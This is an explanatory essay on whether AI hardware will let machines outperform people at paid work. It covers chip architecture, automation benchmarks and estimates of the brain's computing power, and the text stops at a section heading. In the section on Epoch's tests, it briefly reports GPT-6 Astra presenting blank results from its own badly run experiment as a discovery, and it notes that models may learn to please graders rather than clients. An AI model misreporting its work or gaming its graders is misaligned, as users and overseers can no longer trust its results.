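# Will specialised hardware make machines outperform people at paid work, and when?

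## The claim, its parts and the hardware terms it uses

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised computer chips. Some forecasters argue that the properties of these chips will eventually let machines do paid work better and more cheaply than people. Their argument starts by comparing the neurons in brains with the transistors in chips. Brains compute with neurons, cells that signal to one another by firing short electrical pulses. Chips compute with transistors. *AI Chips*, a 2020 guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes these as basic devices that switch between on (1) and off (0). Transistors switch far more often than neurons fire.

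The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he wrote that neurons fire at a peak rate of about 200 times a second, while microprocessors run at about 2 billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more cautious calculation in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that a chip needs 1,000 transistor switches in a row to do the work of one neural pulse. At a billion switches a second, the chip could do the work of a million pulses a second, while the fastest neuron, by their figure, fires a hundred times a second, so the chip would be 10,000 times faster. They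 use this calculation to illustrate how fast human-style thinking could go in principle, and they do not estimate how many transistors it would take to simulate a neuron faithfully.

The raw rates are roughly right. *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* gives measurements from slices of human brain tissue, in which an unusually fast type of neuron reached a mean of 338 firings a second and a momentary peak of 453. Lockwood lists between 1.83 and 1.98 billion cycles a second for the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. The chip's rate is about four million times higher than even the neuron's momentary peak.

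Two more premises complete the argument. The first is that engineers can build a chip for one kind of calculation and leave out the circuitry for everything else, but cannot redesign a person in the same way. The second is that hardware keeps getting faster and more plentiful while human brains stay as they are. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the performance of a single AI chip has risen by roughly 1.6 times a year since 2015, and the total computing capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Analysts usually count that capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100 chip. The argument's conclusion is that machines will overtake people at one paid task after another and take over the work.

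### Four questions inside the claim

Those premises are all about hardware, so reaching a conclusion about jobs means answering four separate questions: whether a machine can do a given task as well as a person, whether it can do it faster, whether it can do it more cheaply, and whether people will then lose the work.

An accountant preparing a small company's annual accounts gathers the year's bank statements and invoices, matches payments to invoices, sorts the spending into categories, and adjusts for things like equipment that has lost value and customers who have not yet paid. Then she draws up the profit and loss account and the balance sheet, and follows up with the owner about any discrepancies.

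Suppose a machine produces accounts that an experienced accountant cannot tell from a colleague's. That establishes the quality of its work but not its speed. In an invented example, the job takes an accountant 20 hours, with 12 spent on the records and 8 spent waiting for the owner to find missing receipts. A machine that works through the records a hundred times faster cuts the 12 hours to about 7 minutes, but it still has to wait 8 hours for the receipts, so the whole job gets done only about two and a half times as fast.

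A faster machine also doesn't always save money. If the accountant charges $60 an hour, her 12 hours on the records cost $720. Running the machine may cost a few dollars, but if she spends three hours checking its output, her checking adds $180. If its mistakes are so hard to find that checking takes as long as doing the job from scratch, the machine saves nothing.

Even if the machine is as good as the accountant, faster and cheaper, she may keep her work. The law may require a person to approve the accounts, lower prices may bring in owners who never paid for monthly accounts before, or she may spend the freed hours advising clients. Her firm may instead employ fewer accountants. This would be displacement, meaning a fall in paid work for people because machines now do it. Displacement can happen even if the machine is not as good, because an owner who wants only rough figures may accept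 worse accounts at a tenth of the price.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, keeps the same distinction. It covers what AI systems can do and how they affect the labour market in separate chapters, and notes that the social impact of a given level of capability also depends on where and how people use the systems. Chips most directly affect speed and cost. They also affect quality through the software that developers train on them, but they have very little effect on who must approve the accounts.

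### Processors, clocks and accelerators

A processor is a chip that carries out instructions, such as fetching two numbers from memory, multiplying them and storing the result. A regular electrical signal, called the clock, synchronises its parts. Each repetition of the signal is one cycle, and the number of cycles per second is the clock speed.

How much arithmetic a chip completes depends also on how many operations it fits into each cycle. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for neural networks, shows the sum. By the figures in ByteByteGo's *How Google’s Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) Works?*, it ran at 700 million cycles a second and did 65,536 multiply-and-add steps in each one. Counting the multiplication and the addition separately:

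65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

The H100's clock runs more than twice as fast as the first TPU's, yet an ordinary processor with an H100's clock would come nowhere near the TPU's 92 trillion operations per second. The usual measure of an AI chip's arithmetic capacity is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Floating-point is a format for numbers with fractional parts; the first TPU's operations used 8-bit numbers, a coarser format. Neither clock speed nor FLOP/s measures how fast a model thinks, because a model must finish a long chain of calculations before it produces even one word. Ege Erdil develops this point in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*.

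The central processing unit (CPU) of a laptop is a general-purpose chip that runs whatever software its owner loads. Google Cloud's technical guide *TPU architecture* gives examples from word processing to controlling rocket engines. This flexibility slows the chip down, because a CPU goes back to memory for every calculation and memory is slow compared with arithmetic. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images, has thousands of arithmetic units working side by side, but each must still fetch its inputs from memory and store its intermediate results there.

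A TPU avoids most of that memory traffic. Its multipliers are arranged in a grid, 128 by 128 or 256 by 256 depending on the version, and each is wired directly to its neighbours. The chip loads one set of numbers into the grid and streams a second set through it. Each unit multiplies, adds and passes its result to the next, without using memory until the whole calculation is done. Because the chip is specialised for this kind of calculation, it cannot run a word processor or process bank transactions.

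The boundary between general-purpose chips and AI chips is partly a matter of judgement, and Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at CSET, told the Associated Press that no completely agreed definition exists. Google Cloud describes the GPU as still general-purpose, whereas CSET counts GPUs as AI chips because they gain efficiency at AI calculations and lose it at others. The broader definition is more useful for judging the forecast, because GPUs do so much of the world's AI computing and have themselves become more specialised. Lockwood lists 528 "tensor cores" on the H100, units that Nvidia added for matrix arithmetic. An accelerator is a chip that does one family of calculations fast, and GPUs that run AI are accelerators. A hardwired chip is more specialised still, because its designers build one particular AI model into the circuits, and it can run little else.

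### Why neural networks suit these chips

The calculations in question are matrix multiplications. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and a neural network is mostly a stack of these grids. The network has layers of simple units, which engineers also call neurons because they loosely resemble biological ones. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight (the strength of that connection) and adds up the results.

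A small layer might have two inputs, 2 and 3, and two units. If the first unit has weights 0.5 and −1, it computes 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. If the second has weights 1 and 2, it computes 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. The four weights form a two-by-two grid, and the layer multiplies this grid by the list of inputs. A simple rule then adjusts the results, for instance by turning negative numbers into zero, so the next layer receives 0 and 8. In a large model, one such grid might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights, and the model contains hundreds of grids.

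Current language models use a design called the transformer, which adds "attention", a way of weighing which earlier words matter for the present one. Attention also consists largely of matrix multiplication. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, analysed one layer of BERT, an early transformer, during training on Nvidia GPUs. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. The remaining 0.2% of the arithmetic took the other 39% of the time, because those steps do so little arithmetic on each number that fetching it takes longer than the calculation. A chip's memory bandwidth, the amount of data per second it can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, can therefore matter as much as its FLOP/s.

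*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, points out that when two square matrices double in width, multiplying them takes eight times the arithmetic but requires moving only four times the data. Larger multiplications therefore make it easier to keep the hardware's arithmetic units busy. According to the chapter, this is a large part of why developers favour networks built from matrix multiplication.

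### Training, inference, tokens and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Training sets the model's weights. In the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm measures the error and works back through the layers, adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over enormous collections of text, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. They then refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. Rewards are easiest to give where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. A program can also check that a balance sheet balances, but this is a weak test of the accounts, because the sheet still balances when someone has recorded a laptop as a travel expense.

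Inference means running the trained model to do work. Each weight then costs about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training costs about six, because working back through a layer takes two further multiplications of the same size, one to find how the error depends on the weights and one to find how it depends on the layer's inputs. For a model with 100 billion weights, leaving aside the extra arithmetic that attention needs on long texts, that comes to 200 billion operations per token in use and 600 billion in training. (Many models send each token through only some of their weights, and then only those count.)

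Training a model and running it also load a chip differently. During training, thousands of tokens pass through the same weights together, so the chip fetches a weight once and uses it many times. The same is true when a model reads a request. But when it writes the answer, Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*, each token depends on the one before, so the model must produce them one at a time, with a full pass over its weights for each. For a single request, the chip does only two operations with each weight it fetches. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) classes the main calculations of training as generally limited by arithmetic and those of token-by-token writing as mostly limited by memory.

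Operators partly avoid this problem by processing many requests together, so that each fetched weight is used for all of them. Speed can then be measured per request or across all requests. If a cluster of chips answers 100 requests at once and writes 50 tokens a second for each, its serial speed is 50 tokens a second and its throughput is 5,000. Someone waiting for one set of accounts cares about the serial speed, but the cost of each set depends much more on the throughput.

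Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which improves results on hard problems but uses more tokens. An agent uses even more tokens. It is a model inside a program that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a file system, and lets it work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. An agent preparing accounts might open the bank file, search the ledger for a payment, find two possible matches, look up the invoice, record the correct match and go on to the next line. At each step the model reads what the tool returned, writes its next action and waits for the tool to respond.

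### From chips to a forecast

Chips are only one of the things that determine how well such an agent does the accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three inputs to progress: computing power, better algorithms, and data. Better algorithms can make up for less computing power. The report cites an estimate that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than its earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored higher on a range of tests. Data matters too, because a model that has seen few examples of a country's accounting rules may apply them badly on any chip. Bostrom also lists the advantages of software separately from those of hardware, and one of them is that a program is easy to copy onto every machine that can run it. Even Yudkowsky and Soares say the speed advantage depends on people first working out how to get computers to do the right sort of calculation.

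Forecasting how specialised chips will affect jobs takes several steps. The forecaster has to decide what would count as outperforming a worker, compare the chips with the brain, measure what specialisation gains and loses, and convert clock speed into the speed at which a model works. Then she projects how chips will improve, works out what a task costs a machine and a person, and counts how many machine workers the available chips could run. After that she can judge whether cheaper machine work would displace people, and try to estimate when. An error in one step can carry into others. If she assumes that a set of accounts takes a tenth of the tokens it really does, she will put the machine's computing cost ten times too low and count ten times too many machine workers.

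## Decide what counts as outperforming a worker

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts use a stricter standard in the surveys they have run since 2016, which ask AI researchers to estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

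A machine that could do everything except cut hair would meet OpenAI's definition but not the surveys' definition. The same is true of a machine that outperformed people at everything while costing ten times their wages, because only the surveys' definition includes cost. Both definitions concern what machines can do, and Grace and her colleagues explicitly told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

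OpenAI's definition also leaves open whether "most" refers to jobs or wages. A firm might employ six clerks at $40,000 a year each and four engineers at $150,000 each. A machine that outperforms every clerk and no engineer would outperform people in 60% of the firm's jobs, but those jobs account for only $240,000 of the $840,000 wage bill, or 29%. The phrase "economically valuable" suggests counting by wages, and by that measure the machine falls well short of "most".

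Some definitions are much narrower. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines the goal as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. It concludes that Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" meets that definition. It also concedes that the definition leaves out most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

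### One task, one occupation or all work

A machine can outperform people at a task years before it outperforms them at a whole occupation or at all work. Sorting a year's bank transactions into categories is a task, while accountancy is an occupation that also includes chasing clients for receipts, explaining tax bills, and deciding whether a client's story about a missing invoice is believable. All work also includes jobs such as nursing and roofing.

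Results vary a lot even within one occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the software that runs finished models. Whether AI appears able to do an AI researcher's job therefore depends on which of these tasks is tested. Workers seem to have noticed the unevenness. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites the group's own polling, which shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

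Even experts' forecasts depend on how the question is worded. Respondents to the Grace surveys expected every occupation to be automated decades after machines can do every task, although an occupation is only a bundle of tasks.

Test builders also disagree about which tasks to sample. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that fields should not be chosen by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so concentrated. Their test has 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately excludes government and real estate. That is a sensible way to follow the best models but a poor way to test OpenAI's definition, since most paid work lies outside those fields.

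### GDPval: single assignments against an expert's

The best-known test that does sample by GDP is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI picked the occupations with the largest total wages among those where at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product. In one example from Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?*, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a price list. In another, a government service representative answers an email about a savings plan.

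Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled human and machine work on 220 of these tasks and decided which was better or whether they tied. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so one model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

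The main score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rated the machine's work as good as the expert's or better. Because ties count in the machine's favour, a machine as good as the expert would score somewhat above 50%. If two equally good accountants competed and graders called 10% of their contests ties, each would win 45% and score 55%.

In the original 2025 GDPval results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came top with 47.6%. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 74.1% for its GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI has since built a successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on the new test than GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced. OpenAI runs this test internally,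 and a gain in points alone doesn't show how often the model matches an expert.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built a harder test, the Remote Labor Index, from finished freelance jobs. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, together worth more than $144,000. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and a few long ones raise the mean to 28.9.

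The agent gets the same client brief and input files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one project in which a client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model in mid-2026, made a far better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were still crude and the work would not have passed.

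The testers try hard not to underrate the machines. Each agent has up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A second agent acts as a demanding client and sends work back until it accepts the result or the budget runs out.

When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Scale AI calculated that it had earned $1,720, about 1.2% of the projects' total value, so the projects it passed paid less than average. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The newest scores, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, are 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for the company's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score has risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months, although the best model still fails most of the projects.

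### METR's time horizon: how long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something else: how long a task a model can manage, counted in the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's researchers time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have the model attempt the same tasks. Then they fit a curve to its successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is:

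chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of 4 hours and a k of 1 succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. An employer who needs 80% reliability should therefore use it only for tasks that take a person up to an hour, despite its 4-hour horizon.

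A time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it as much as on the model. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. OpenAI's estimates for October 2026 give much stronger agents a 46% success rate on the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% on those that would take four to eight. Fitting the curve to the middle of each range gives a horizon of a little over two hours, about the same as GPT-5's fourteen months earlier. The agents had improved a great deal since March, when they managed only 23% and 13%, but the tasks differed from METR's, and OpenAI had estimated their lengths rather than timing people.

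For some work, the time a task takes people doesn't predict whether a model can do it. When the Center for AI Safety grouped its freelance projects by how long they had taken people, the models' success rate didn't fall as the projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet they can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

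### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the models' work against the criteria that a human colleague's work would have to meet. Each model had to find the relevant context and use the right tools itself. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In the October round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average.

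In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported the next round in November, with six models. Graders marked the work by hand, giving Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

Most of the failures came from poor judgement. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also rated their own output above better work by people. In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those blanks as an important discovery about them. In the same round, Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to read, despite having been given plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

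Hong and her co-authors have already removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that task.

### Why the measures disagree

In the autumn of 2025, the best model scored 47.6% on GDPval and the best agent 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of that gap comes from how tasks are given to the machine. A GDPval request spells out everything the worker needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out things like where in the files to find a number, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A whole project also has more steps that can go wrong. If a job has five steps and a machine gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all five only 59% of the time. The mix of work matters too, since the Remote Labor Index's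 freelance projects include a lot of animation, audio and 3D modelling.

AI research shows the same gap between doing parts of a job and doing all of it. Agents can already do many of the component tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave them an entire project, inventing a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gains.

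Averages can hide unreliability. Epoch's graders could give Fable 5.2 a score of 82% and still reject its work on every task, because work that meets most of its criteria may be unusable. If a task has ten criteria and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. IBTimes UK reports a better measure of reliability than an average. On a test of questions about spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts. Its ordinary accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always fails the same questions, to about 91%, if every question carries the same small risk. A manager can learn which questions to keep away from the machine if it always fails the same ones, but has to check everything if the risk is spread evenly.

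How bad the failures are also matters, because a win-or-tie rate counts a report that recommends fraud the same as one that lacks a useful detail. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often found its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated roughly 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

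The scoring method can even change which model wins. Anthropic's page gives two sets of scores for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% on the share of criteria met, but Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785 on Elo, a rating from head-to-head comparisons. The reversals are bigger across tests. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch's tasks, while OpenAI's own results put Astra ahead by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work that gives partial credit.

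Human experts are slow and expensive judges, so developers would like machines to do the grading. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until its pass rate for older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. When they tried it on two new models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. The judge ranked the models well but badly overstated how good the newer ones were.

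One reason is that checking a project takes the same skills as doing it. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive AI-generated image of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was a shapeless mass. A grader had to open the 3D file in the right program to catch this. A model may also learn to please a grader rather than a client, and thezvi makes roughly that complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Human experts also disagree with each other. In GDPval, pairs of experts agreed only 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Although those rates are close, the freelance results are a good reason not to trust an automated grader on models newer than the ones its builders tuned it on.

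Whether a machine outperforms a worker also depends on which worker it is compared with, and whether that worker can use the machine. On an Epoch task that involved analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor, but not of an employee. GDPval compares a machine working alone with an expert working alone, whereas a firm could also give the expert the machine. If the two produce better accounts together than either does alone, the firm may have reason to keep its accountant even if the machine outperforms her when she works without it.

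Working together saves much less time than the machine's speed suggests. The GDPval experts took 404 minutes on an average task, and GPT-5 took about four and a half, roughly 90 times less. But if an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing the result, and redoes the work herself in the 61% of cases where it isn't good enough, the average becomes:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times faster than working alone. Better models leave less work to redo, but the time spent reviewing limits the gain. Even if GPT-5's work had always been good enough, an expert who still spent 109 minutes checking it would have been only about 3.6 times faster.

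### Writing a claim that can be judged

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* is a good model for a forecaster. Its author, Anson Ho, picked tasks from his own work, such as moving an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and its newsletter. He said a task would count as done when the result was good enough that he would want to use it. For the article he gave a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028. He also made clear that success at the tasks would not mean he expected to lose his job. A claim about machines outperforming workers needs at least this much detail, and usually more:

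- Tasks. Name the work and how to sample it, so that nobody can choose the easy cases afterwards. Say what the machine receives at the start and whether it may ask for help.
- Quality bar. Say who judges and what fails. The freelance marketplace Upwork, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, had experts write 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each of 322 client jobs, and a job could count as complete only if it met all the critical ones. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation.
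- Comparison worker. A novice, a typical employee and a leading expert are very different opponents, and so is any of them with an AI system to help.
- Cost. Count the checking and the repairs as well as the computing.
- Speed. Measure from the request to the accepted result, and report it next to the quality. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, the company gives a score of 72.6% on a test of computer use together with the roughly 40 minutes each task took.
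- Date. Give a deadline and a probability.

The claim "AI will soon be better than accountants" is too vague to test. A testable version might give a 70% probability that all of the following will happen by 31 December 2028. An AI agent will prepare annual accounts for 100 randomly chosen companies with fewer than 20 employees, starting from the owner's unsorted records and able to email the owner with questions. Three experienced accountants, who don't know which accounts the agent prepared, will find at least 95 sets fit to file and none with an error that changes the tax due by more than 1%. Accountants with five years' experience and the usual software, including AI, will do no better on the same companies. The agent's accounts will cost less than half as much as theirs, including all human checking, and will be ready in half the time.

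## Compare the hardware with the human brain

Tests of paid work show what today's machines can do, but not how much computing power they would need to do the rest. The human brain is the only thing that already does all the thinking in paid work, so forecasters use it as a reference point. If someone could express a brain's work in FLOP/s, forecasters could compare that number with existing chips to see whether they are powerful enough. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two early forecasters of AI, used such estimates to predict when computers would catch up with people.

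The most thorough attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to do any mental task a person can, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. This number may be far more than the minimum. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one, since that many bricks would be enough but a better design might need fewer.

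### From synapses to FLOP/s

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts signals. When a neuron fires, its pulse, or spike, travels along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it makes other neurons slightly more or less likely to fire. Each synapse has a strength, much like a weight in a neural network. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses (10^14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or a hundred trillion), and Carlsmith estimates that a spike reaches each one between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average:

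10^14 synapses × 0.1 = 10^13 spikes through synapses per second

10^15 synapses × 1 = 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

The next step is to decide how much arithmetic reproduces the effect of one spike. The simplest model needs one FLOP, because the computer just adds the synapse's strength to a running total for the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP to cover complications, such as how a spike's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds. That gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

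Carlsmith also budgets between 100 and a million FLOP/s for determining whether a neuron fires. Across about 10^11 neurons, this again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks learning probably fits in the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He doubts that the brain's other signals, including chemicals that drift between cells, would add much to the total, because most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

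The firing rate strongly affects the result. Bostrom's 200 spikes a second was a peak, and the average is far lower because spikes use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie, whom Carlsmith cites, calculated from the energy supply that neurons in the brain's outer layer, the cortex, average about 0.16 spikes a second. At 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

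Many estimates are higher because they assume neurons fire faster. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per firing and by the maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second, and gets between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. With Carlsmith's average rates, the same calculation gives between 8.6 × 10^12 and 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Popular accounts often use the higher figures. For example, NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices* puts the brain at 10^18 operations a second.

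### Checks from vision, physics and wiring

A second method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, and scales up the computing power they need to the size of the whole brain. In his shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith applies it to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec had estimated that it takes 10^9 calculations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its actual output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

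Carlsmith does a similar sum for the visual cortex, the region that processes what the eyes send. One image-recognition network uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, which makes 10^10 FLOP/s. Suppose that the visual cortex is a tenth of the brain, that it spends 1% of its capacity on this task, and that recognising pictures as well as people do would take 100 times the network's computing power:

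10^10 × 100 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 10^15 FLOP/s

Carlsmith admits that some of these inputs are "very made-up", and less favourable choices push the answer up to 3 × 10^17.

Physics suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, or roughly 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erases eight bits. The limit isn't certain, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOPs and a computer can in theory do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. Several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that matching the brain takes far less computing power than this.

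Carlsmith's last method compares how much information brains and computers can move internally. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that the brain moves no more information than an Nvidia V100, a 2017 chip that does about 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check this estimate.

Joseph Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and sees a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. Neuroscientists have no consensus, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. Later authors still rely on his work. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10^15, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and allows for an error of a factor of ten either way.

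### Counting messages instead of calculations

The least certain number in Carlsmith's first method is the arithmetic per spike. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* avoids it by measuring communication alone. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a measure that engineers devised for supercomputers. The test gives a computer a huge random network of points joined by links, or edges, and times how fast it can follow the links outwards from a starting point. In the brain, the points are neurons, the links are synapses, and each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversal:

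(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × (0.1 to 2) spikes per second = (0.18 to 6.4) × 10^14 TEPS

In November 2014 the best supercomputer on this test, Sequoia, managed 0.23 × 10^14, just inside the bottom of the brain's range.

Communication probably limits both brains and chips. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that a chip uses about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10^−15 joules) to add two 32-bit numbers and about 64,000 times as much to fetch them from memory. Levy and Calvert (2021) report a large gap for the brain too, in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. An earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 3.5 watts for long-distance communication and 0.1 watts for computation. A chip with many arithmetic units but slow memory could therefore match the brain in FLOP/s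 and still perform worse.

By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 can do enough arithmetic to match the brain. But its memory bandwidth is 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a machine that had to fetch one byte for each of 10^14 spikes a second would need about 30 H100s.

TEPS has weaknesses as a measure. It leaves out signals inside neurons, and its test network has about 32 links per point, whereas each neuron has thousands. The test is also hard for computers because the network is random, so they have to keep jumping to unpredictable places in memory. Accelerators running neural networks usually fetch weights in long, orderly blocks, so a low TEPS score would probably understate how well they do this work. AI Impacts also converted its TEPS estimate for the brain into 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s using the ratio of arithmetic to communication in a few supercomputers, but nobody knows whether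 brains have a similar ratio.

### What the energy costs

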